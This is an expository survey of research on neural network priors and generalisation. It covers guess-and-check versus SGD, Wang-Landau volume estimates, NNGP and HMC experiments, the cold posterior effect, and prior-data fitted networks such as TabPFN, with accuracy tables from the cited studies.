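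Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, but further training improved almost all of them, to about the accuracy of networks trained from ordinary random starts. In this task, networks that generalise as well as trained ones fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data. This contradicts the volume hypothesis, though the guess-and-check networks' 82.8% accuracy is still far above the 50% expected by chance.

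The largest training sets in these experiments had 32 images, because the number of random networks that guess-and-check must try rises exponentially with the number of examples. On average, the share of fitting networks that also label one more example correctly equals their test accuracy. If that accuracy stayed at 83%, the probability that a random network fits 1,000 images would be about 10⁻⁸¹.

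### Measuring volumes too small to sample

Physicists have a method for estimating volumes this small, the Wang-Landau algorithm. It takes a random walk through parameter space while keeping a running estimate g(A, Q) of the volume of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. At each step, it proposes a small change to the weights, which would change the accuracies to A′ and Q′, and accepts the change with probability

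min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

The algorithm then multiplies the estimate for the walk's current pair of accuracies by a fixed factor. This drives the walk away from common pairs and towards rare ones. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, it reduces the factor and continues until the estimates settle. At perfect training accuracy, the value of Q with the greatest volume is roughly the test accuracy that guess-and-check would reach.

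*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied this method to a small fully connected network and a data set of points arranged in spirals. Typical networks with no training errors had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a related method, based on simulations of molecular motion, to four tasks. Typical networks with a low training loss generally did better than networks trained by SGD.

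These results support the volume hypothesis, but the advantage over SGD depends on width. The published version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), reports a larger advantage in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples the advantage disappears once the network is wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the amount of training data explains why Peleg and Hein reached the opposite conclusion. They ran the Wang-Landau algorithm on convolutional networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, using all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The base model has about 76,000 weights. For comparison, they trained the same networks with gradient descent adapted to binary weights. The longest Wang-Landau run took 645 hours.

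With 30 MNIST images, the base model's random solutions typically scored 28.5%, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table shows how far gradient descent was ahead in each case, in percentage points:

| Data set and model | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
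| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The accuracy gap between random solutions and gradient descent was always smaller with 600 images than with 30, although in one case it grew again after 300. A gap in percentage points must eventually shrink as both methods approach 100%, but the ratio of their errors did not always fall. On MNIST, the base model's random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three models on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Whether the difference between the methods shrinks with more data therefore depends on the task and on how it is measured.

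Even with 600 images, gradient descent was still 5.4 to 13.5 points ahead, so these experiments did not reproduce the result of Yang and colleagues, in which random solutions generally did better than SGD. Pakman and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones, whose weights vary continuously. The amount of data may therefore only partly explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

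The studies also disagree about how the shape of a network affects random solutions:

| Study | Setting | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation, mathematical proof | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes, up to 32 images | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes, up to 600 images, binary weights | Better | Mixed |

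Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the particular networks and data sets. Comparing guess-and-check with SGD within a single study is more informative. Peleg and Hein found that SGD improved with width while guess-and-check did not, so the benefit of width in their tasks came from SGD. Extra depth harmed guess-and-check and either harmed SGD or did not affect it, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They expect that depth could help both methods with enough data, but guess-and-check is too slow to test this.

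### How long the initial scale stays visible

Peleg and Hein showed that the initial weight scale can matter a great deal to SGD. Das and colleagues measured how much of this effect remains after different kinds of training. They trained nine-layer residual networks with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, starting from 25 weight scales, the largest of which was 25 times the smallest. They then compared the average test accuracy at different scales. With batches of 128 images, the difference between the best and worst scales was:

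| Training procedure | Difference in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | 4.7 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Well-tuned SGD, learning rate 0.1, with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images | 0.0 points |

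With SGD at the low learning rate, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though the networks at every scale fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. The well-tuned recipe had the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

The initial scale of the weights can still affect their values after training, as in the two-weight network f(x) = abx. Gradient descent with very small steps changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, so a² − b² stays constant. If the target is f(x) = x and the weights start at a = 3 and b = 1, they end at about 2.85 and 0.35. If both start at 0.5, they both end at 1. Both runs reach the same function, but in a large network with many ways to fit the data, such differences in the weights can affect which function training reaches.

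A penalty on large weights makes the imbalance a² − b² decay at a rate proportional to the learning rate times the penalty's strength. SGD's random batches also reduce the imbalance, but at a rate proportional to the square of the learning rate divided by the batch size. Das and colleagues add up each effect over training to estimate when a network's initial scale should stop mattering.

For SGD at the low learning rate, the total effect of the randomness was about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, so it makes sense that longer training hardly helped. With a learning rate of 0.01, a penalty totalling 0.94 left a difference of 17.4 points between scales, while one totalling 4.7 reduced it to less than a point. The formulas come from much simpler networks, and Das and colleagues use them to organise the results, not as a proven theory.

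Training could remove the effect of the initial scale without removing the architecture's bias towards particular functions. Batch normalisation cancels any constant factor in the weights that feed into it, so in these networks the initial scale should have little effect on which labellings a random draw produces. It has a large effect on training, because weights 25 times as large have gradients 25 times as small, so an SGD step changes them 625 times less relative to their size. Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient, which reduces the factor to about 25.

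The 26.5-point difference is therefore mainly evidence about training that starts from nearly the same prior over functions. When the difference disappears, the training recipe has made the initial scale irrelevant. The architecture could still favour the same functions at every scale, and this experiment would not detect that.

Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the prior. Their results are good evidence that regularisation matters, but testing their claim about the prior would require changing the prior over functions and seeing whether the trained networks change too. The earlier experiments with tanh networks did this by varying the weight scale, since a larger scale makes random tanh networks more complex. The trained networks did change, although the scale also affected the gradients.

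### How much the prior accounts for

Random networks that fit the training data do much better than chance, so gradient descent is not necessary for generalisation. In Peleg and Hein's task with 16 images, guess-and-check achieved about 70% of the improvement over chance that well-initialised SGD did. For the base model of Pakman and colleagues on MNIST, random networks achieved 38% of the trained networks' improvement over chance with 30 images and 83% with 600.

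The prior does not determine which function training produces. SGD gave very different results when started from different initialisations with the same prior over labellings. When some of the labels were random, it mostly found functions that were rare under the posterior. The posterior best predicts what trained networks learn when the labels are clean and there are enough data to concentrate it on a few functions. It predicts differences between training procedures poorly, because procedures that start from the same prior can generalise very differently.

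## Predictive accuracy of exact and simulated Bayesian inference

If the initialisation distribution is a good prior, conditioning it on data should give accurate predictions, whether or not ordinary training resembles Bayesian inference. The NNGP formulas give these predictions exactly at infinite width, but for finite networks researchers have to run long simulations that draw networks from the posterior.

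### Exact inference on images

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* compared NNGPs with trained, fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. To use the exact formulas, it treated classification as regression, with a target of 0.9 for the right class and −0.1 for every other class. The networks learned from the same targets, and validation accuracy determined the settings of both methods. With ReLUs, the test accuracies were:

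| Training images | Trained network | NNGP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.52% | 92.79% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.71% | 97.65% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.64% | 98.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.25% | 36.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.45% | 47.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.13% | 55.66% |

The NNGP's lead on the largest MNIST training set is 11 of 10,000 test images, but its lead on CIFAR-10 is clearer. Groups of 100 test images with a higher predicted error, as measured by the NNGP's predictive variance, also had a higher actual error. This variance doesn't depend on the training labels, only on how the kernel relates each test image to the training images.

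Fully connected networks ignore the arrangement of pixels, which is why even the better CIFAR-10 scores are low. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to convolutional networks and to the neural tangent kernel. Their best CIFAR-10 results with infinite networks were:

| Architecture | NNGP | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 62.4% | 61.5% |
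| Convolutional, no pooling | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 84.8% | 83.7% |

Infinite fully connected networks were more accurate than finite ones, even when the finite networks were trained with large learning rates and weight decay. Finite networks matched them only when the researchers averaged the predictions of several, which suggests that their lower accuracy came mainly from random variation between training runs. For convolutional networks without pooling, the kernels were more accurate than finite networks with basic training, but combining weight decay with early stopping raised the finite networks' accuracy by 10 to 15 points, above that of the kernels. With pooling, finite networks were more accurate even with basic training, and averaging several of them increased the difference.

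These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, Das and colleagues reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10 with well-tuned residual networks. The best kernel result that Lee and colleagues list is 89.8%. That kernel does not correspond to any finite network, and its designers tuned its settings on the test set. Recent theory has moved towards kernels that adapt to the training targets.

### The cost of exact answers

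The computation needed for Gaussian process prediction grows with the cube of the number of training examples, m, because it involves solving m linear equations in m unknowns. Elimination removes one unknown at a time, and each removal updates up to m² numbers. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this takes about 40 trillion steps, which is manageable on modern hardware.

Computing the kernel can take longer than solving the equations. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images with 1,024 locations each, so a network with pooling requires a matrix with about 60 million rows. Lee and colleagues report that computing the kernel in this case typically took 1,200 GPU hours. The NNGP kernel needs about half the memory and computation of the tangent kernel.

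Image classifiers are usually trained on altered copies of each image, such as flipped or shifted versions, a practice called data augmentation. Ten copies of each image would multiply the number of kernel entries by 100 and the computation needed to solve the equations by 1,000. Lee and colleagues instead split the enlarged data set into batches, made a separate prediction from each batch, and averaged the results. Ten batches of the original size take only ten times the original computation, but the method leaves out all covariances between images in different batches. The scores in the second table come from this method.

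Numerical precision sets another limit. The pooled kernel barely varies in many directions, and with 32-bit numbers, rounding errors become larger than this variation at around 10,000 images. Lee and colleagues estimate that with 64-bit numbers this would not happen until around ten billion images.

### When the posterior converges too

The limit theorems of the earlier sections concern the prior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the posterior converges as well. Let ℓ(f) be the likelihood of the training data under the function f, and let h(f) be any bounded, continuous quantity that we want to predict. By Bayes' theorem,

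E[h(f) | D] = E[h(f) ℓ(f)] / E[ℓ(f)]

where the expectations on the right are over the prior. If ℓ is also bounded and continuous, both of these expectations tend to their values under the NNGP as the network widens. So does their ratio, provided the limiting marginal likelihood is not zero. The likelihood must depend on the parameters only through the network's outputs on the training inputs, and must not change with width. Gaussian noise and the usual softmax likelihood for classification both qualify. Convergence of the predictive mean and variance, which are not bounded, needs a further condition on the prior.

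Hron and colleagues checked the theorem with a version of guess-and-check that allows for noise. They drew two million random networks at each of four widths and kept each one with probability proportional to its likelihood. For networks with three hidden layers and a small regression data set, they kept 3,187 networks of width 1 and 8,596 of width 1,000. As the width grew, the mean and variance of the kept networks' predictions became indistinguishable from those of the NNGP and clearly different from those of the tangent kernel.

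The theorem applies to a fixed data set and gives no rate of convergence. The marginal likelihood, which is the denominator in the formula for the posterior, is tiny for realistic data sets, so the prior must be extremely close to its limit before the posterior is close to its own limit.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling from random networks is infeasible for realistic data sets, so researchers use Markov chains. The simplest chains propose small random changes to the parameters and explore too slowly to be useful. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes larger moves by simulating a particle sliding over a surface whose height is −log p(θ | D), so probable parameter settings lie in the valleys.

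Each iteration starts by giving the particle a random momentum r, with one Gaussian component for each parameter. The algorithm then follows the particle through many short "leapfrog" steps of size δ:

r ← r + (δ/2) ∇ log p(θ | D)

θ ← θ + δ r

r ← r + (δ/2) ∇ log p(θ | D)

The algorithm computes the gradients by backpropagation on the whole training set. Exact motion would conserve the total energy H = −log p(θ | D) + ½|r|², but the steps are approximate. The algorithm therefore accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)) and otherwise returns to the starting point. This test corrects for the errors in the steps, making the method exact in the limit of long runs.

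The errors tend to oscillate instead of building up. In one trajectory that Neal plotted for a network with 239,370 parameters, the energy stayed within about 0.3 of its starting value over 100 steps. A rise of 0.3 would still leave a 74% chance of acceptance.

That network was a convolutional network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Its run of 500 iterations passed through the training data 100,000 times and took 11 days on one graphics processor. Only the last 200 iterations included the acceptance test, and the network still misclassified more than a quarter of the validation images. Neal's run on the molecule data was more practical, taking ten hours for 4,000 iterations of 2,500 leapfrog steps each. He thinks Bayesian networks may be worth the computation on moderate-sized problems like this one.

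### A run on 512 processors

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied HMC on a much larger scale, using 512 of Google's machine-learning processors. Their main model was a 20-layer residual network. On CIFAR-10 they ran three chains and kept 720 networks, each produced by about 70,000 leapfrog steps. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They intended it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a practical method.

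The table compares HMC with four alternatives. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to SGD's steps and omits HMC's acceptance test. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Same label as HMC |
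|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between chains) |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |

On ordinary test images, the posterior predicted much better than a single trained network and slightly better than an ensemble of 50. None of them used data augmentation, one of the most effective tools of ordinary training, because randomly altering the training images has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. With augmentation, a similar 20-layer network trained by SGD in another study reached 92.2% accuracy.

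HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted images is harder to explain. It did worse than all the methods that approximate it, and slightly worse than a single SGD network. Incomplete sampling may be part of the reason. Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of this in the chains' predictions on ordinary test images, but *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined the same samples on other data and found larger differences. The chains agreed on 90% of ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% in some other data sets, and their accuracies differed by up to 8 percentage points on some corruptions. Chains that had fully explored the posterior would agree much more closely.

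The choice of weight prior made little difference to performance. A wide range of prior variances gave better results than SGD, and only very small variances seriously hurt performance. On a data set of film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic distribution. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the prior over functions depends more on the architecture than on the weight distribution. They suggest that larger weights mainly make each sampled network more confident, and that averaging many overconfident networks can still give sensible probabilities when the networks disagree.

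Neal is puzzled by both the insensitivity to the prior and the failure on corrupted images. He would like to repeat the experiments with better step sizes and with prior scales learned during sampling rather than fixed.

### Cold posteriors

A year before those runs, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that Bayesian predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD. The predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature T below 1:

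p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. At T = 1/10, every training example counts ten times and the variance of a Gaussian prior shrinks to a tenth. As T approaches 0, the distribution concentrates on the most probable weights.

For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy improved markedly at temperatures below T = 1/10, and at T = 1/10,000 the cold posterior beat SGD. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that low temperatures were common in earlier papers on Bayesian networks, in one case because of a programming mistake.

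This cold posterior effect matters because T = 1 gives the best predictions on average if the prior and likelihood are right and the inference is exact. A consistent advantage for lower temperatures therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails. Wenzel and colleagues tested their inference on data generated by small random networks, for which the prior and likelihood were correct by construction. T = 1 was best in this test, and their sampler, which is related to Langevin dynamics, agreed with HMC. These networks had only ten units per layer, so the test is weaker evidence about the large networks.

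### Is the Gaussian weight prior to blame?

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. When they drew 20-layer networks with standard Gaussian weights, a typical network gave high probability to the same few classes for every image, though the favoured classes varied between draws. Changing the prior variance did not remove the cold posterior effect, and in fully connected networks the effect grew with depth and width.

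The random draws alone are not enough to judge the prior's predictive accuracy. They resemble the nearly constant labellings that deep ReLU networks produce, and a few training images with different labels rule out such functions. Predictions then depend on the relative probabilities of the remaining functions, which typical draws do not show.

Changing the shape of the prior gives more direct evidence. In experiments by Vincent Fortuin and colleagues, heavy-tailed weight priors improved predictions and reduced the cold posterior effect. But *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that priors based on data seem to reduce the effect only in smaller models, and that the effect grows in larger ones. The effect can grow even when the new prior is better. If the new prior raises accuracy by one point at T = 1 and by two points at T = 0.1, the gap between the two temperatures widens by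 one point.

### Augmentation and labels that are too clean

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. Using the original study's code, they found that the effect on CIFAR-10 disappeared when they turned augmentation off. They argue that training on many altered versions of an image provides more evidence than the likelihood accounts for, and that a lower temperature compensates for this.

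Augmentation can't explain the effect on the film reviews, because the original experiment used none there. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 was best for the same architecture on the same reviews, but they used HMC and a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, so either change could explain the different result. There is also evidence that augmentation doesn't fully explain the effect on images. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites work by Seth Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted even with a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation.

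Another explanation, due to Laurence Aitchison, is that the likelihood assumes noisier labels than the data contain, because the makers of image data sets discard ambiguous examples. Suppose three people label each image independently, and an image enters the data set only if they agree. If each would answer "cat" with probability p, the chance of a unanimous "cat" is p³. A standard likelihood uses p, so the label's log-likelihood is only a third of what it should be. Setting T = 1/3 for the likelihood corrects this. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* reports that such curation explains only part of the effect. The effect also vanished in the CIFAR-10 experiment without augmentation, even though the data were just as curated.

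These explanations are compatible. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, reproduced the effect with each of the three factors alone. Underfitting may be common to all three cases. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), which includes work by Yijie Zhang, Yi-Shan Wu and colleagues, proves that a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits. Lowering the temperature then helps because it gives the data more weight. On this account, the effect is evidence that the model as a whole keeps the networks from fitting the data well enough, but it does not show which part of the model is responsible.

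### When the approximation is at fault

The inference can also be wrong, and with practical methods it often is. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, and the data determine this sum well but not the difference between the weights. In the exact posterior, each weight has variance 0.505 but the sum has variance 0.02, because errors in one weight cancel errors in the other. Mean-field variational inference can't represent this cancellation. Its best approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.0198, which is far too small, and the sum a variance of 0.0396, which is almost twice the exact value. Setting T = 1/2 halves both variances, which makes the variance of the output nearly right.

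Cheng and colleagues tested how much such errors matter compared with the prior. They combined seven approximate inference methods with four weight priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student's t) on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and without data augmentation. For a given method, the four priors gave nearly the same results at each temperature, despite their very different tails. Results differed greatly between methods. Mean-field methods showed a strong cold posterior effect and had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperatures. Methods that train several networks together while pushing them apart showed a much weaker effect and often matched or beat SGD.

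Cheng and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on whether standard priors are adequate, but it supports only the limited conclusion that replacing the Gaussian with another simple distribution is unlikely to help someone who uses these approximations. The earlier gains from heavy-tailed priors came from sampling methods that approximate the posterior more accurately, so a crude approximation may hide differences between priors. Their study also fixed the scale of each prior and gave every weight an independent distribution, so it did not test priors with more structure.

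The amount of data also matters. *Priors Matter* (2025), which studies Bayesian networks in reinforcement learning, cites a proof that under certain conditions, including a large sample, changing the temperature does not affect predictive performance. A reinforcement learning agent starts with very little data and relies on its uncertainty to decide what to explore, so a poor prior could do more harm in this setting than in image classification.

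### Designing the prior over functions

If the standard prior is inadequate, one remedy is to decide what kind of functions the network should produce and then choose the weight prior to match. In the simplest version, the user plots random functions drawn from the prior, as Neal did, and increases the scale of the input weights if the curves look too smooth for the task. Ba-Hien Tran and colleagues automate this. The user picks a Gaussian process whose draws have suitable smoothness and size, and an algorithm adjusts the weight prior until random networks produce similar functions. Inference then proceeds as usual, using a finite network whose prior reflects the user's choice of functions.

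The drawback of matching a Gaussian process is that a closer match gives the network more of the Gaussian process's assumptions, including any that a finite network would otherwise avoid. The method is most attractive when the user knows how smooth the function should be or how large its values should be, which is more likely in a physical regression problem than in image recognition.

Other proposals take the prior from data. Fortuin and colleagues examined the weights of networks trained by SGD and used priors with similar features, such as heavy tails. Tommy Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) learn a prior from a collection of related data sets, so that a network for a new task starts from what the earlier tasks have in common. Such a prior can encode regularities that nobody could write down, but it needs suitable earlier tasks. It also no longer describes a network at ordinary initialisation,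 so good predictions from it are not evidence for the initialisation distribution.

### Crediting the prior for a good score

Every accuracy in these experiments depends on the likelihood as well as the prior. In the earlier Gaussian process example, with prior variance 1, covariance 0.8 and noise variance 0.1, the predictive mean was 0.8/1.1, or 0.73. Multiplying all three numbers by ten gives 8/11, the same value. A prior over functions about three times as large therefore gives the same predictive mean if the noise variance is also ten times as large, and the two models have the same accuracy. Lee and colleagues tuned the noise variance separately for each kernel, so their scores support each kernel only in combination with its tuned noise variance.

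Equal accuracy also doesn't imply equal predictions. Langevin dynamics came within 0.3 points of HMC's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the two methods gave different labels to 8.5% of the test images. A low score can come from the inference method rather than the prior, since mean-field inference performed poorly with the same priors that worked well with other methods.

To show that the prior affects accuracy, one has to change it while keeping the rest of the procedure as similar as possible. The NNGP experiments do this by changing the architecture. Adding global average pooling to a convolutional network raised the best NNGP accuracy from 73.2% to 84.8%, and both results used exact inference and the same type of likelihood. This is good evidence that a prior that largely ignores where an object appears in an image suits this task better than one that doesn't.

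## Training tabular models on data from random networks

Gaussian process formulas and Markov chains require a new computation for every data set. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) instead trained a single network once to make Bayesian predictions for any data set it receives. They called it a prior-data fitted network (PFN). Training it requires only artificial data sets, which random neural networks can conveniently generate. PFNs are mainly applied to tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of patients or loans, to predict one column from the others.

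### Learning to predict like a Bayesian

To make an artificial data set, one draws a network's parameters from the prior, feeds the network random inputs and records its outputs as labels. A transformer then reads some of the rows with their labels and predicts the labels of the rest. Each training step uses new data sets from new random networks and adjusts the transformer's parameters to give the correct labels a higher probability. After training, these parameters stay fixed. Given a real table, the transformer reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels in one pass.

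Guess-and-check helps explain why this works. Suppose that, of all the random networks that fit the labelled rows D, 80% give a new input x the label 1. The transformer's input contains only D and x, which isn't enough to identify the network that produced the data. Among training examples with this D and x, the correct label is 1 in 80% of cases, so the best prediction is the Bayesian predictive probability, 0.8.

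Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Let p be the exact predictive distribution and q the transformer's prediction. The average loss is then

E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

where the expectations are over data sets drawn from the prior. The entropy H(p) = −Σ p log p is the loss of an exact Bayesian, which the transformer can't change. The divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so lowering the loss brings q closer to p. In the example, predicting 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.500 and predicting 0.6 gives 0.592. The difference of 0.092 is the divergence.

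Unlike Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a PFN does not require calculating a prior probability or a likelihood. It can therefore use any prior that a program can sample from, including one in which the architecture itself is random.

Müller and colleagues first tested PFNs on Gaussian processes, for which the exact answer is known. The PFNs' predicted means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. For Bayesian neural networks with two layers of up to 64 units, a PFN reached the same loss as a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about 10,000 times faster, not counting the time spent training the PFN. *Universal priors* (2026) also found that a trained transformer came close to the exact Bayesian estimator on a different problem, where the prior was simple enough that the exact answer could be calculated. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers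 Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, extended the approach from making predictions to sampling from the posterior, and their samples were similar in quality to those from standard methods.

### From a random network to a causal graph

Müller and colleagues generated training data for their first tabular model by drawing an architecture and its weights at random, feeding in independent Gaussian inputs, and labelling each row by whether the output was above the median. They tested the PFN on about 20 real data sets with only 30 labelled rows each. Its average rank among eight methods was 2.8, compared with 3.4 for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and 3.8 for a PFN trained on Gaussian process data. Random networks were therefore a useful prior for real tables, at least when data were scarce. But the researchers had tuned the distribution over architectures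 on six other real data sets, so the prior was not simply a standard initialisation.

In this prior, the input columns are independent and the target is always computed from them. Columns in real tables are usually correlated, and the target can cause the other columns, as when a doctor predicts a disease from its symptoms. A structural causal model can represent both. It is a graph without loops in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus random noise.

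Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, built structural causal models from random networks. They sampled a multilayer network, deleted a random set of its connections, added noise at each unit, and read the features and the target from randomly chosen units. Two columns in the resulting table can help predict each other even though neither causes the other, for example when both units receive input from a third that is not in the table.

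In smaller training runs, the causal prior gave an average log loss of 0.771 on real test tables, compared with 0.811 for the plain random-network prior. Mixing the two gave 0.770, so adding the plain networks barely improved on the causal prior alone.

In a wide random network, every input has about the same influence on the output, but in real tables a few columns often matter more than the rest. Hollmann and colleagues therefore multiplied all the weights leaving each input by a random factor, much like the relevance scales that Neal gave to his inputs.

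### The TabPFN recipe

The second version of TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, described, uses a more elaborate generator. It makes each data set as follows:

1. Draw the overall settings, such as the numbers of rows and columns and the difficulty of the task.
2. Draw a random causal graph. Some graphs have separate parts, so that some columns carry no information about the target.
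3. Give each edge a random function. Many are small networks with standard random initial weights and a randomly chosen nonlinear function, such as a sine or a step. Others are random decision trees, or rules that turn numbers into categories.
4. For each row, feed random noise into the nodes that have no causes and pass the values along the edges, adding Gaussian noise at each one.
5. Choose some nodes at random as features and one as the target, and record their values.
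6. Distort some columns, round others into bins, and delete some entries to imitate missing data.

The transformer then predicts hidden targets as before. Training took two weeks on eight GPUs and ran for about two million steps with 64 data sets each, or roughly 130 million data sets.

On real data sets with up to 10,000 rows, this one model took a few seconds and was on average more accurate than tree-based methods tuned for four hours on each data set. Hollmann and colleagues recommend other methods for larger data sets and for regression targets that change very abruptly.

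TabPFN's prior is a distribution over whole tables, including the inputs, whereas initialising a single architecture gives a distribution only over functions from inputs to outputs. Random networks are just one ingredient of TabPFN's prior. Hollmann and colleagues also chose the prior's settings by random search, judging each candidate by its results on real development data sets. These did not overlap with the test sets, but real tables still contributed to the prior's success.

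### Varying only the prior

New tabular models often change the prior, the architecture and the amount of training together, so it is hard to tell which change caused an improvement. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) changed only the prior. They trained a small version of TabPFN on 40,000 artificial data sets from each prior, then tested it on 52 real classification tasks. Of these, 21 came from *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of 51 data sets chosen from 1,053 candidates, and the rest came from OpenML-CC18, an older collection.

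The table gives the average area under the ROC curve. With two classes, this area is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Prior | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| First TabPFN: causal models from random networks | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| First TabICL: adds functions made of decision trees | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Second TabICL: more varied functions and columns | 0.79 | 0.72 |
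| Bouadi and colleagues: five kinds of function, one kind per table | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Bouadi and colleagues: several kinds within each table | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Bouadi and colleagues: full version, with added data problems | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Tree-based functions help because many real rules have sharp thresholds, such as a lender refusing anyone whose income is below a fixed amount. A tree can represent such a rule exactly, while a network of smooth units needs large weights to approximate it. Combining several kinds of function in the same table helped even more. Adding missing values, outliers and other defects improved the simpler new priors. However, the full version, which had every component and became harder during training, was no better than the best simple one.

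These differences are large, but they come from very short training runs. Here, the model trained on the first TabPFN prior scores barely above chance on OpenML-CC18. The original TabPFN model, trained on about 9.2 million data sets from a mixture of this prior and plain random networks, averaged 0.89 on 30 tables from the same collection. The experiment shows how much a small model learns from 40,000 data sets, and the ranking could change with full training.

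*Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared several existing priors using a single architecture and found that different priors worked best on different data sets. Statistical similarity between the artificial and real tables explained only part of the results, so a prior that produces realistic-looking tables is not necessarily the best one.

### Priors for causal effects and clusters

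Artificial data can also contain answers that are missing from real data. For example, a medical record shows a patient's outcome either with a treatment or without it, but a random causal model can generate both. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, used random networks to build such models and trained transformers to estimate treatment effects. They used a separate prior for each set of causal assumptions, chosen so that enough data would determine the effect.

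If the data can't determine the effect of changing a variable, the model's answer depends on its prior. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer data on two variables, T and Y, that fit T causing Y and Y causing T equally well, so more data of the same kind would not help. The model's prediction for Y if someone changed T was a half-and-half mixture of the answers implied by the two explanations. Telling the model which variable was the cause resolved the ambiguity.

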